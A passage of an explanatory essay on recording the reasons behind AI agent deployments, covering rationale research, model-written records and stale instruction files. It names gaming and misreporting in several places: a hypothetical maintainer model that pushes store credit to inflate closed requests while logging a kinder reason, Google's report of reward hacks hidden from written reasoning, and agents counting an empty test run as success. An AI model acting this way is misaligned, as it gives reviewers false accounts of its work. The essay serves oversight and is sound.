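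Horner and Atwood recommend giving designers some security and restricting access to sensitive rationale. The shop could keep the frank part of its record where only reviewers can read it, and could note an objection without naming the person who raised it. It would still have to name the manager who made the decision, because a reviewer needs to know who had the authority. But restricting access may not keep a document out of a lawsuit.

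### Questions that nobody foresaw

Even a designer with plenty of time and nothing to fear has to guess what later readers will ask. Horner and Atwood argue that the relevance of information depends on the reader's situation, so designers cannot recognise which of their reasons matter until someone asks about them. Recording everything is too much work, but if designers record only what seems important, they may leave out something a reader needs.

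Suppose two years after the deployment, some of the shop's customers have their own AI agents, which file complaints for them and ask for store credit because it arrives sooner. The record allows credit for "customers who ask for it". In 2024, nobody at the shop had reason to consider whether a request from a customer's software counts.

In a 1996 study, Karsenty gave designers documents describing an earlier mechanical engineering design and the reasons for it, then examined the questions they asked while considering whether to reuse the design. According to Horner and Atwood, questions about rationale were by far the most common, and the documents contained answers to only 41% of them.

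Sutcliffe and Ryan instead describe the 41% as a share of all the designers' questions, and say the unanswered ones concerned matters such as how the device carried out its functions. This would be a milder finding, since a record of reasons is not meant to explain a mechanism. But the causes that Horner and Atwood report fit their own version better, because they explain why rationale was missing. Some gaps arose because the analysts had left out questions, options or criteria, some because the method was inadequate, and some because of a lack of understanding.

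Whichever version is right, readers' questions went unanswered more often than not. How much that matters depends on whether they can ask someone instead. Designers who can ask a colleague will soon stop opening a document that usually lacks the answer. For a reviewer of the refund agent, with nobody left to ask, answers to four questions in ten would be much better than none. A percentage also gives every question equal weight, but the agent's purpose matters more to a reviewer than the reason for its 60-day rule.

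### How well researchers tested the records

Karsenty's study is unusual because it tested a record with its intended users. Burge surveyed evaluations of rationale systems and found that many projects, perhaps most, had received little or no empirical evaluation after more than thirty years of research. Few studies had examined what practitioners needed.

Branham, Harrison and McCrickard reached a similar verdict in *Making Design Rationale Matter*, forty years after the field began. Researchers had put more effort into building new systems than into testing them, most tests took place in laboratories, and the field tests were often informal. Few of the systems came into practical use in industry. They concluded that the basic claims, that design rationale is useful and usable, remained unsubstantiated. They found this ironic because the field began with Rittel trying out IBIS on real planning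 problems.

The smaller studies had mixed results. Sutcliffe and Ryan mention one by Jorgensen and Aboulafia, whose students found QOC very useful for organising and documenting a design but less so for communication and reflection. In another, Buckingham Shum watched pairs of software designers and found that QOC both helped and obstructed them. Both studies concern people who were using the notation to design something, so they provide no evidence about whether the result helps a stranger who reads it two years later.

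Chakrabarti's experiment comes closer, because its maintainers did inherit their predecessors' reasons, but they were AI models looking after short instruction files.

Records of design rationale may have been useful even though few designers kept them. Grudin's argument predicts that people will seldom write even very valuable records if the benefit goes to someone else. Designers' choices are therefore good evidence of the effort of writing records, but only weak evidence of the benefit of reading them.

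Horner and Atwood go further, arguing that the real goal is better designs and that researchers should concentrate on helping designers with the problem in front of them, including through less permanent communication such as conversation. This is sensible advice for a team that is still together, but conversation leaves no record for a reviewer who cannot talk to the team.

### Naur's argument that documents can never be enough

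*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) gives a reason to think that even a full and honest record would lack something essential. Naur argues that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how their program deals with some part of the world. He calls this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone who has a theory can do a thing well and can also explain it, answer questions about it and argue for it.

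Naur holds that nobody can fully write such a theory down. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. To change a program well, a person has to see how a new demand resembles what the program already does.
2. People recognise resemblances of this kind without being able to state the criteria, as they do with faces and tunes.
3. A document can contain only what its writer is able to state.
4. A document therefore cannot contain everything that a person needs in order to change the program well.

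His main evidence is the history of a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One group built it, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. The second group received the annotated code, extensive written design discussion, and personal advice. Several of its major proposals still relied on patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity, rather than on facilities that the documents discussed at length. Members of the first group spotted these cases instantly and proposed simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without such guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but formless additions had made it ineffective.

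The case is good evidence that the documents were not enough. It doesn't show that they were of little use, because no comparable group had to manage without them. Naur concludes that rebuilding a theory from documents alone is "strictly impossible", but he also warns that trying to do so would be costly and might produce a theory that differs from the original.

This weaker claim is the one that should worry a later reviewer, who needs to recover only enough of what the deployers knew to judge the agent. That judgement can depend on whether the agent's behaviour resembles something the deployers ruled out. Suppose the agent starts offering customers a choice between $50 in cash and $60 in credit. The managers who wrote the record had rejected offering credit first, because people who are owed money would take it as a refusal. They could probably say at once whether the new offer amounts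 to the same thing. A reviewer has to work it out from one line of explanation, and two careful reviewers might disagree.

Naur's own remedy is for new programmers to learn the theory by working closely with people who already have it. The shop could follow this advice by having the next customer service manager do a trial review of the agent while the outgoing manager is still there to correct the review. The corrections would show which parts of the record a newcomer misreads.

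### Parnas and Clements on writing a tidier account than the truth

A year after Naur's paper, Parnas and Clements's *A Rational Design Process* (1986) argued for writing the documents anyway. It does not mention Naur, and it begins by admitting much of what makes designs hard to explain, including that no software project proceeds rationally. Customers don't know exactly what they want, designers discover important facts halfway through, and teams sometimes choose an idea because somebody has been hoping to try it out.

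Parnas and Clements advise designers to fake a rational process by producing the documents they would have produced if each decision had followed properly from the one before. They compare this to mathematics, where the first proof of a theorem is often found through a tortured process. Mathematicians polish the proof before they publish it because readers want to know why the theorem is true. People who read software documentation likewise want to understand the program rather than follow its history.

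Parnas and Clements have a low opinion of documentation written as an afterthought, partly because its writers have worked on the system for so long that they take its major decisions for granted and carefully record the small details they expect to forget. A manager who first documented the refund agent after a year might explain a rule about date formats and never mention why the shop wanted an agent. Parnas and Clements recommend that designers write the documents as they design. If a fact is not yet available, the designers mark the gap and carry on.

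They also keep one part of the untidy history. Their policy is to record every alternative they considered and rejected, with the reasons for considering and rejecting it, because maintainers will have the same questions years later.

The paper's evidence is the requirements document for the software of the A-7E, a US Navy aircraft. Requirements documents usually fall out of use once coding starts, but years after this software entered service, the organisation that tested it still used the document to choose tests, and engineers consulted it to find out what a change could affect. Parnas had helped to write the document, and the paper doesn't compare the project with a similar one that lacked such a document. A requirements document also covers what software must do more than why. The example shows that people will keep using a carefully written document if it helps them with their daily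 work.

Parnas and Clements partly answer Naur. Readers can learn a great deal from an account that omits much of what its writers knew, if the writers designed it around the questions readers will ask. Parnas and Clements do not show that such an account could have saved the compiler Naur describes.

The tidying can mislead a later reviewer in a way that doesn't matter to a programmer. If the 60-day rule began as somebody's guess and the processor's fee was noticed only afterwards, a polished record would give the fee as the reason, and a reviewer would mistake it for the original justification. The advice on changes is riskier still. Parnas and Clements want designers who change a design to rewrite the documents as if the change had been there from the start. That gives a programmer one consistent description to work from, but it would erase the original purpose, which a reviewer needs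 to know to judge whether an agent still serves it. The shop can keep most of the benefit and avoid this loss by dating each reason and marking the ones it supplied later.

### How far architecture decision records spread

Architecture decision records take much less work to write than a QOC diagram or the documents for the A-7E, and they are more widely used. *Lore* (2026), which proposes storing reasons in the messages that accompany code changes, reports that governments and companies have adopted architecture decision records.

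The best count comes from Buchgeher and colleagues, who searched public GitHub repositories for text files containing the word "decision" in suitably named locations and checked the results by hand. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026) reports that they found 921 repositories with at least one record. The number of projects adopting the records was rising, according to *Context Matters* (2026), but about half of the repositories had fewer than five. *Context Matters* takes this as a sign that many teams gave up after a trial. Some may have, but a small project might make fewer than five decisions worth recording.

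The count covers only open-source projects, and *DRAFT-ing Architectural Design Decisions using LLMs* (2025) notes that it may not represent industrial software. It would also miss records that a team keeps in a wiki. Still, 921 is a small number for all of public GitHub. Zarzycki's census, which covered only popular repositories, implies that about 6,000 have an instruction file for coding agents. The two searches differ in date and method, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but Grudin would have expected instruction files to be more common. A developer who writes one can see the agent behave better the same afternoon, while the benefit of a decision record comes later and often to somebody else.

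Projects that kept up their records over time usually did so as a team rather than leaving the work to a single architect. A shop that relies on one manager to maintain its deployment record may therefore struggle to keep it up.

*Lore* points out that even lightweight decision records are separate files that someone has to update by hand, and that they routinely go stale. They are also too coarse for many purposes. A team might record why it chose one database over another, but not why a particular function handles errors the way it does. Such smaller decisions are more numerous and more often lost. The refund agent has a decision record for its $200 limit, but nobody would write one for the instruction to check the order date first.

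### Which obstacles are weaker for agents

An agent's configuration is already mostly text, which makes it less work to record the reasons behind it. The deployer can add a reason to an instruction without special notation or a separate program. For example, "Offer store credit only to customers who ask for it" becomes "Offer store credit only to customers who ask for it, because people who are owed money take it as a refusal." The addition takes a few seconds, and the reason stays beside the instruction it explains.

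The larger change is that the agent can read the reason too. An agent told why the shop doesn't want to push credit has some basis for deciding whether to offer $60 in credit against $50 in cash, which the instruction alone doesn't cover. The person who writes the reason gets a better agent immediately, which narrows the gap Grudin described between those who do the writing and those who benefit from it. No earlier kind of design rationale had this advantage, because a bridge or a compiler works the same whether or not anyone has explained it.

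The size of the advantage is uncertain. Chakrabarti's experiment cannot settle the question, since the executor never saw the comments. Developers already have this incentive, yet most of the directives in Zarzycki's census came without a reason. Either the benefit to the agent is small, or developers have not noticed it, or they are unwilling to spend even a few seconds explaining an instruction that seems obvious at the time.

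A reviewer also needs reasons that don't help the agent. The refund agent can use its purpose and the reasons for its limits to handle a customer well, but it doesn't need to know which manager approved the limit, that the shop decided against hiring more staff, or what share of wrong refusals the shop would tolerate. A deployer who writes reasons only to improve the agent will leave these out. Recording them is still work for the writer that benefits someone else.

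Fear of blame may grow stronger because the agent might repeat anything it reads. If a customer asked why the shop won't refund a faulty item bought 70 days ago, the agent could explain that the shop expected to refuse some valid complaints and preferred that to paying a fee. A customer could also argue with a reason more easily than with a rule, for example by offering to cover the fee. The shop therefore has good grounds for keeping its frankest reasons out of the instruction file. It then needs a separate document for them, which means extra work and a risk of neglect, as separate documents always have.

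Retrieval is a smaller problem now that language models can search records by meaning, but the models help less with using what they find. A model can quickly find the sentence about the processor's fee, but somebody still has to check whether the processor charges it.

Unforeseen questions are less of a problem for the writer of a deployment record than for the designers Horner and Atwood had in mind, whose readers might want to maintain a product, reuse part of it or learn from it. Most of what a reviewer of an agent will ask is known in advance. The other questions arise because the world has changed, such as the one about customers' own agents, and the reviewer has to answer them by reasoning from the deployment's purpose.

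The cognitive and organisational obstacles are much the same for AI agents. Putting reasons next to instructions doesn't make a deployer think of more options. Because agents are cheap and quick to set up, companies tend to give them only as much attention as they give small tools, even when the agents hand out money. Unless someone in the organisation asks for the record before the agent starts work, the person best placed to write it will usually have something more urgent to do.

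## Having AI models write the record

A shop manager who has no time to write a deployment record might well ask a language model to do it. The model could interview the deployer before anyone configures the agent, or search messages and edit histories for reasons that people have already given. If a model also edits the configuration, it could log its own reasons as it goes.

All of these make records easier to produce, but they also remove a useful warning sign, the blank field a reviewer sees when a busy manager skips it. A model seldom leaves a field blank, because it can write a plausible reason for almost any choice.

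### Interviewing the deployer before configuration

An interview starts with whatever the deployer can say about the agent they want, and should end with a draft record in their own words. Suppose the shop's manager types "We need an agent to handle refund requests." A model that drafts the record without asking questions might produce "Purpose: resolve refund requests efficiently and improve customer satisfaction." The manager accepts this because they don't object to either goal, but it would not help a reviewer decide anything about store credit.

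It is better for the model to ask the manager a question, such as "If the shop owes a customer $80 and the customer would settle for store credit, which should the agent offer?" The manager might answer, "The money, or they'll think we're refusing them." The exchange takes ten seconds, and the record then includes part of the purpose, a rejected option and the reason for rejecting it.

Krijgsman, Maillette de Buy Wenniger and Maathuis (2026), in *Capturing Design Intent Before The Code*, present a system called Sdlicit that is meant to work this way for software design:

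1. An engineer supplies a client's brief, and Sdlicit turns it into a structured statement of work. If the brief is too vague, the system asks for clarification instead of inventing what is missing.
2. Sdlicit takes the engineer through architecture decision records one field at a time, checking whether each entry is adequate and comparing it with earlier records.
3. A component called the Socratic Solicitor can interrupt with a single question about a hidden assumption, a contradiction, a poorly justified decision or a stakeholder the engineer has not considered. It never proposes a solution.
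4. From these documents, Sdlicit generates requirements, user stories and test scenarios, with links back to the earlier documents.

Another component keeps a profile of the engineer's expertise and preferences, so that the questions suit that engineer. Krijgsman and colleagues want engineers to state and defend their intent before implementation begins. Sdlicit can point out decisions an engineer has overlooked, but the engineer is supposed to make them.

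A deployer could use a similar process for an agent, but nobody has tested the interview yet. Krijgsman and colleagues switched off the Socratic Solicitor in every experiment because it needs a person to answer its questions, and they left user studies for later.

The researchers tested the rest of Sdlicit on a client's brief for a time-tracking application and compared it with a single prompt to a model. Sdlicit took about 32 minutes per run, and the single prompt took about one minute. Sdlicit's documents contained about 87 cross-references on average, against 16 for the single prompt. All of these pointed to something that existed, although about half of the single prompt's references would not have done so without the researchers' filtering. But a valid reference shows only that one document mentions another, and a decision can cite a requirement that had nothing to do with it. Sdlicit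 scored 54% and the single prompt 41% on a rough measure of how many requirements the later documents covered, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

The missing interview matters because the brief leaves the client's purpose unclear. The client complains that the current timesheets do not reflect reality, because a researcher who works 150 hours on a project budgeted at 200 has to report 200. But the client also wants software that helps a researcher who has logged 80 of 100 expected hours "close the gap". The client may want accurate timesheets or ones that satisfy the funder. These purposes would lead to different software, and only the client can say which they want.

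Even in a good interview, a manager who fears blame can give a safe answer to a model as easily as to a form, and one in a hurry may agree with whatever the model suggests. Krijgsman and colleagues cite research suggesting that people over-rely on incorrect AI output unless something makes them think the output through. A long interview would also take time, which was one of the designers' complaints about QOC.

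### Replaying ten real decisions

Krijgsman and colleagues also had a model make the decisions without an engineer. They gave Sdlicit only the original problem descriptions from ten decision records in Semantic Kernel, an open-source project run by Microsoft. A stronger model then compared Sdlicit's decisions with those of the project's developers.

Four of Sdlicit's ten decisions matched the developers'. The other six differed, and the judging model rated all six as justifiable. For example, the developers had decided not to build a connector for Entity Framework, a Microsoft tool for working with databases, and instead to add connectors for individual databases as the need arose. Sdlicit decided to build the Entity Framework connector, and the judging model rated that decision as coherent and reasonable.

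This may be acceptable in a tool that gives design advice, but it is a problem for a later reviewer. A model can argue plausibly for an option that the people involved rejected, so the quality of an explanation is not evidence that anyone believed it.

Sdlicit did worse on the rejected options. The judge found that they diverged from the developers' options in eight of the ten records and partly overlapped in two. This happened even when the decisions matched. For example, the developers had considered three ways to let a model call functions: changing the project's shared interfaces, leaving them alone, or building a separate planner. They left the interfaces alone, and Sdlicit's record gave the same decision, but the four options it listed as rejected included extracting the calls from plain text and supporting only one tool. A reviewer who relied on this record would see those four options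 instead of the alternatives the developers had listed.

The test was small, and the model that wrote the records was also small and came from the same company as the judge. A larger model might match more decisions. But as Krijgsman and colleagues point out, any brief leaves many plausible options open, so even an excellent model would have to guess which ones people had discussed.

### Extracting reasons from discussions and commits

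Extraction avoids some of this guesswork because it starts from what people wrote. For the refund agent, the sources could include emails, meeting notes and the edit history of the instruction file. The model would list the reasons it found, each with its source. The deployer has to do very little, and the method still works after they have left.

Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, first measured how much developers had recorded about why they changed code. They chose 63 code changes from five widely used Java projects and read the related commit messages, bug reports, discussions, code reviews and comments. They found a goal (what the developers wanted the change to do) for 61 of the changes, a need (why anyone wanted the change) for only 34, and alternatives the developers had considered for 9.

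These figures may be somewhat high, because the researchers excluded very large changes and changes with several purposes, whose reasons are harder to identify. On the other hand, they did not search chat logs or mailing lists, which might have contained more reasons.

The reason for a change was often outside the commit message. In OkHttp, a library for making web requests, the message for one change was just "Dropping ALPN support". (ALPN is part of how two computers set up a secure connection.) The explanation, a bug in Android 4.4 that caused crashes, was in a code comment and two bug reports.

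Sun and colleagues then built Argus, a tool in which a language model labels each sentence that expresses a goal, a need or an alternative, and then writes a short summary from the labelled sentences. The researchers compared Argus's output on 50 of the changes with their own reading.

| Kind of reason | Relevant sentences that Argus found | Sentences it labelled that were correct | Cases where it gave a reason and the sources had none |
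|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 95.5% | 76.6% | 2 of 50 |
| Need | 91.1% | 39.2% | 9 of 33 |
| Alternatives | 80.0% | 15.4% | 9 of 14 |

Argus missed few reasons, but it wrongly labeled a lot of other material as reasons. It did worst on needs and alternatives, the things a reviewer would find hardest to work out from the configuration.

Most of the invented reasons came from real sentences that the model had misread. One change only removed an unnecessary package, but a linked bug report described a fault in debug logging, and the model treated that fault as the reason the change was needed. In another case, the model labelled an option as a rejected alternative when the developers had adopted it. A similar mistake could make the refund agent's record state the opposite of the shop's policy, and a reviewer who followed the link might miss it because the quotation would be genuine.

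Sun and colleagues also tried two newer models. With the original prompt, the overall share of correct labels was 51.4% for o4-mini, 42.3% for GPT-5.2 and 29.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers suggest that stronger models may read too much into background remarks. But they had developed the prompt for o4-mini. With prompts of their own, GPT-5.2 reached 52.4% and Gemini 3 Flash 32.9%, so the original prompt explains all of GPT-5.2's shortfall but little of Gemini's.

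Companies have since released stronger models, which may make fewer mistakes. But these models still can't extract a need that nobody wrote down, and almost half of the changes had no written record of the need.

Twelve Java programmers who tried Argus found its summaries useful for understanding unfamiliar changes. They could judge whether an explanation was clear, but anyone who does not know a change, including a later reviewer, has difficulty noticing that its explanation is false.

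### Logging reasons when a model edits the configuration

A model that edits an agent's configuration can record its reasons at the time. *Automated Decision Logs in AI-Assisted Coding* (Osmani, 2024) proposed an early version of this for coding tools, in which the developer tells the model to keep a file of what it did, why and how. Osmani found such logs very useful in practice and thought they might capture alternatives a person would overlook when coding quickly. He warned developers not to trust the log without checking it.

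The model has plenty of material for explaining its edit, including the request, the old configuration and any evidence it consulted. Having to state a reason may even improve the edit, as it seemed to for Chakrabarti's AI maintainers. But the model can log a good argument for an edit even if that argument had nothing to do with why it made the edit.

Suppose the shop asks a model to maintain the refund agent's instructions and sets it a target of closing more requests within a day. The model adds the instruction "Mention store credit first" and logs the reason "Store credit reaches customers sooner than a card refund." That reason is true and supports the change, but the model may have made the edit because, in the data, customers who are offered credit often stop writing back and their requests then count as closed. A reviewer who believed the log would think the change was meant to help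 customers.

Krijgsman and colleagues draw a similar distinction between correct and faithful citations. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, but it is faithful only if the model actually used the document to produce the statement. In their test of Sdlicit's search component, about 97% of the claims in its answers followed from the documents it had retrieved. They acknowledge that this cannot show whether the answers came from those documents. Some methods examine the model's internals to find out, but a shop that rents a model over the internet usually has no access to them.

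The shop could still run an experiment by giving the model the same task many times, but with store credit taking as long as a card refund. If the model adds the instruction just as often, speed was probably not the cause. The shop could then restore the original refund times and remove the target for closing requests. If the model then stops adding the instruction, the target probably was the cause.

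This works only if the shop has kept the original inputs and can still use the same version of the model. It can also mislead when either of two reasons would have been enough on its own, much as removing one of the duplicate 60-day instructions changed nothing.

To decide whether to keep the instruction, a reviewer needs only a sound argument for it, wherever the argument came from. The reviewer needs to know the cause when checking whether the model is maintaining the agent for the shop's purpose or for something else, because the cause will also affect the next edit.

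### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but training can make this text less informative for reviewers looking for the real causes of an action. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives an example from a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacks, or taking shortcuts, to the model's written reasoning.

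According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, as measured by how often terms related to hacking appeared. But signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at roughly the same rate. This is evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

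Suppose that the number of hacks also rose by 26%, from 1,000 to 1,260. The number of silent hacks would then have risen from 112 to about 459. Someone who searched the reasoning for hacking terms would have seen a large improvement, even though silent hacks had quadrupled.

Google discovered this because it could recognise hacks from the solutions themselves. Nobody could have counted the omitted shortcuts from the written reasoning alone. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

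### How far this applies to deployment records

A company could put similar pressure on a model's logged reasons. A planned version of *CoMRAT* (2025), a tool that analyses the rationale in commit messages, would score the rationale in proposed code changes. Such a score might encourage people to explain their changes, but a model trained to raise its score could learn to produce reasons the scorer accepts without making better edits. Penalising a model for logging bad reasons could also teach it to log better-sounding reasons for the same edits.

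Google's result came from training, where a penalty changes the model itself over many attempts. Reading a log, or telling the model that someone will read it, does not change the model in this way, so the experiment does not show that a model becomes less candid when its prompt mentions a review. A shop might still create some pressure against candor if it rewrote the prompt after every embarrassing entry until such entries stopped, but the experiment did not measure that effect.

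The run was also small and not part of any production model, and it concerned shortcuts on training tasks. A shop can't use the figures to estimate what share of a model's reasons for configuration changes will be missing.

A log may be less reliable than written reasoning because a model often writes the log after acting, for somebody else to read, whereas it writes its reasoning before it acts and can be influenced by it. Even the reasoning is incomplete. At the beginning of training, Google's model already left 11.2% of its hacks out of its reasoning. Cheng adds that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what appears in their reasoning, so how much a reviewer can trust the reasoning may depend on the model.

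The shop should judge the edit separately from the model's explanation of it. If the model logs that it put store credit first to close more requests, the shop should reverse the edit but keep the log entry. Training the model not to write such entries could remove the explanation without changing the behaviour.

### Safeguards for records that a model helps to write

The shop can require the model to state its reason before it makes an edit, and have the software save that reason before the edit goes through. What a language model writes depends on the text it already has, so the reason can influence the edit only if it comes first. The entry should also include a predicted effect that the reviewer can check, such as "more customers will get their money within a day". Recording the reason first does not prove that it caused the edit, because the model may have settled on the edit earlier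 in its reasoning.

A person should write down the purpose of the deployment. A model can ask questions and point out vague answers, but it cannot work out what the shop wants by reasoning about refunds, just as Sdlicit could not work out what Microsoft's developers had decided. The manager should answer in their own words before seeing any suggestions.

Each extracted reason needs a link to its source and the exact words that support it. Software can confirm that the source exists and contains those words, but a person has to check that the words are about the choice in question. Meng and colleagues recommend that an agent's logs record actions people would recognise, which makes links to those logs easier to check. For example, "offered store credit" is much more useful than a string of technical messages.

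The record should also mark every inferred reason as inferred. Sdlicit shows how easily an inference can become part of the documentation. If an engineer saves a decision record without listing the requirements it serves, the software infers them and fills in the list. Unless the software labels these entries, a reader could think that the engineer had chosen them. For the refund agent, the labels might look like this:

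| Entry | Where it came from | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent should settle valid complaints within a day | The customer service manager wrote it before deployment | The manager's signed entry |
| The 60-day rule avoids the processor's fee | A model extracted it, and the finance manager confirmed it | An email from the finance manager, with the sentence quoted |
| The agent writes short messages, perhaps because most customers use phones | A model inferred it | None found |
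| The agent does not reply on Sundays | No reason found | None found |

The last row allows a model to report that it found nothing. Without that option, the model may guess about staffing or religious observance, and the reviewer will spend time investigating the guess.

The labels have to stay with the entries when someone copies or summarises the record. If a guess loses its label, another model may later find it and cite it as evidence. Sdlicit reduces this risk by adding its statement of work to its searchable store only after the engineer accepts it. But people can accept a document without reading it closely, so reviewers should treat "accepted by the manager" as weaker evidence than "written by the manager".

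The shop's staff won't have time to check every entry, so they should start with the limits that protect people. A wrong guess about why the agent writes short messages would do little harm. But if a model wrongly guessed that the payment-method rule was meant to simplify the accounts, a reviewer might remove the rule when the accounting software changed.

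## Keeping the record true as the agent changes

A deployment record that is accurate when the shop writes it can be wrong a month later, because people keep changing the agent. The refund agent's record could stop matching the agent in at least five ways. The examples are invented.

| What changes | Example | Effect on the record |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A supervisor tells the agent to ask for a photo of every fault | The record has no reason for this rule, which makes no sense for missing goods |
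| Tools | The shop connects a tool that issues discount codes | The list of permissions is incomplete |
| Model | The shop moves to a newer model | Reasons based on the old model's weaknesses may no longer apply |
| Memory | The agent saves a note that customers usually accept credit, and reads it before each conversation | The note works like an instruction, but no entry covers it |
| Owner | The customer service manager leaves | The record names someone who can no longer decide anything |

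Changes to the model and the memory are the hardest to notice, because the agent's behaviour can shift while the instruction file stays the same.

### How often descriptions go stale

The best data come from coding agents' instruction files, because a program can compare these files with the code they describe. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, examined 612 such files from 356 repositories. "Context rot" is their name for the growing mismatch between a file and its project. They used an existing checker that picks out the names of functions, files and other pieces of code from each instruction file, confirms that each one existed when the instruction file first appeared, and looks for it in the current code.

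The checker flagged 230 of 18,048 references (1.3%) as stale. They came from 82 repositories, or 23.0% of the sample. One of the researchers inspected 50 of the flagged references and found that only 32 (64%) were actually stale. The checker also missed any reference added after the file's first version. The true share of affected repositories could therefore be higher or lower than 23.0%, and Treude and Baltes treat the figure as evidence that such checks are feasible.

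Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, studied a larger sample and corrected for false alarms. They collected 41,090 path claims (references to a file or folder in the project) from 3,346 open-source projects. Their program could not find 5.3% of these paths, but many of the missing paths were examples or locations on a user's own computer. In a review of 180 missing paths, 42% were real errors, which gives an estimated error rate of about 2.2%. The rate for READMEs, the introductory files written for people, was similar at 3.5%.

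Ghimire and Damian also followed 44,732 claims that were correct when written. Within a typical follow-up of 1.7 months, 1,151 went stale, and by the end developers or their agents had repaired 61% of these. Most repairs came in the same commit as the code change. Claims not repaired then tended to stay wrong, and those still unrepaired at the end had been stale for a median of 59 days.

The low error rate partly reflects the short follow-up. About 1% of claims went stale each month. If that rate continued for two years, about a fifth would go stale at some point, though many would then be repaired. The rate may fall with time, because most of the stale claims went stale early, but a short study is bound to find mostly early cases.

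A deployment record will probably be harder to keep accurate than a list of folders. An agent that looks for a missing folder gets an error, but no error appears when the reason for a refund limit stops being true. Companies may also be less diligent about updates than open-source projects. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files never changed after their first commit.

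### Rules that were never true

Ghimire and Damian also checked 184 dependency rules, which state which parts of a program may use which other parts or outside libraries. They confirmed that 33 of these (18%) were already broken on the day they were written. This is probably an undercount, because five of 40 rules that had seemed intact turned out to be violated when checked more closely. Only four of the 184 rules held at first and broke later.

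In 26 of the 33 cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file, so the rules had not gone out of date. At least some of them described a program that the team wanted but did not yet have. One project banned MUI, a library of interface components, and explained that the team was removing it. MUI imports fell from 132 when the rule appeared to 74 at the end of the study. Another project banned a data-format package from its business code, and the number of violations stayed at 107. The count alone doesn't show whether that team meant to convert the old code, cared only about new code, or had forgotten the rule.

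If a description no longer matches the agent, the maintainer should correct the description. But if a rule states a wish, the maintainer should not rewrite it to match what the agent does, because that would erase what somebody wanted. Some sentences could be either, such as "The agent offers store credit only to customers who ask for it." A maintainer who reads this as a description might update it after noticing that the agent now offers credit to most people. The reviewer would then lose the evidence that the shop never wanted this.

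Ghimire and Damian advise developers to mark which rules are goals, list the current exceptions and give the direction of change. The shop could label each entry in its record as a fact or a rule. A rule the agent does not yet meet might read "Goal: settle complaints in every language our customers use. The agent currently handles only English."

### What agents do with an outdated entry

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents correct outdated instructions as they come across them, using three real instructions that had gone out of date. Two models fixed bugs in 732 runs, with each instruction left stale, corrected or removed.

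One instruction gave a command for running tests in a folder that had since moved. Agents used the old location in 78 of 80 runs. The command then ran no tests, but the way the agents had shortened its output made the failure register as a success. In 19 of 40 runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 first checked its repair with a command that tested nothing. The agents still fixed nearly every bug, so the problem didn't show in their success rate.

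Across the three instructions, agents acted on an outdated path in 133 runs. Only 21 of their final reports mentioned the mismatch, and no agent in any run corrected an instruction file. Nobody had asked them to, since the task was to fix a bug. People had also overlooked the same lines, which survived 2, 13 and 4 later edits to their files. Together with the repairs that Ghimire and Damian saw, this suggests that the best time to correct an entry is when someone makes the change that outdates it, because those who run into the error later tend to work around it.

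Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the existing code used another. Agents followed the file in 90.1% of choices. Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and still mostly followed the file, while Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, reported it in only two. When the researchers added a sentence telling the agents to follow the existing code and list every inconsistency they found, the agents followed the code in 91.4% of choices and reported conflicts in all 160 runs.

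The shop should copy the request to list inconsistencies. The instruction to follow existing practice is riskier, because it could override a rule that describes how the team wants the code to change. In the project that was removing MUI, an agent would see 132 uses of it and might add another. Xu and Wu did not test such a case, since the file was the outdated source in all their projects.

### One history for the configuration and the record

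The shop can keep the agent's configuration and its deployment record in the same version-control system, so that one commit changes both. A reviewer can then open the record as it stood on the day of a disputed refund. For the parts of the configuration stored elsewhere, such as the model and the limits in the payment system, the record needs a version number or a dated copy.

Software can issue reminders to update the record. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a script that runs at the start of each session and warns the agent if recent commits changed the code but not the matching specification. Outdated documents had misled that project's agents at least twice. In one case, the agent based its calculations on data fields that developers had replaced but the specification still listed, and the code looked fine until it was tested.

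The system can also reject any configuration change submitted without a reason. It cannot easily distinguish a real reason from "update rules", so the shop might ask what prompted the change and which entries in the record it affects. Somebody could answer "none" to the second question, but they would have to think about it first.

New entries should supersede old ones without erasing them, as in an architecture decision record. Suppose the payment processor changes its terms and now charges its fee only after 90 days:

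| Date | Rule | Reason | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2024 | Refuse refunds on orders older than 60 days | The processor charges a fee after 60 days | Superseded on 3 June 2025 |
| 3 June 2025 | Refuse refunds on orders older than 90 days | The processor now charges the fee after 90 days | Current |

A reviewer who finds that in March 2025 the agent refused a 70-day-old order can see that it followed the rule in force at the time. If the reviewer had only the current entry, the refusal would look like a mistake.

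People can add late explanations in the same way. *Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing signed permissions on agents, lets someone approve an action after the agent's request was blocked or referred to a person. The approval becomes a new signed entry and leaves the original unchanged. A supervisor who changed an instruction in a hurry could likewise add the reason the next day, in an entry with that day's date.

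Permanent storage conflicts with people's right to have their data deleted. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory in agents, points out that a store which never deletes anything cannot honour a deletion request without breaking its own rule. The record seldom needs customers' details, but the agent's memory may be full of them, so the shop should not keep a permanent copy of everything the agent remembers. It could keep the notes that work like instructions, such as the one about customers accepting credit, and leave out anything about a particular person.

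### Checks that software can run

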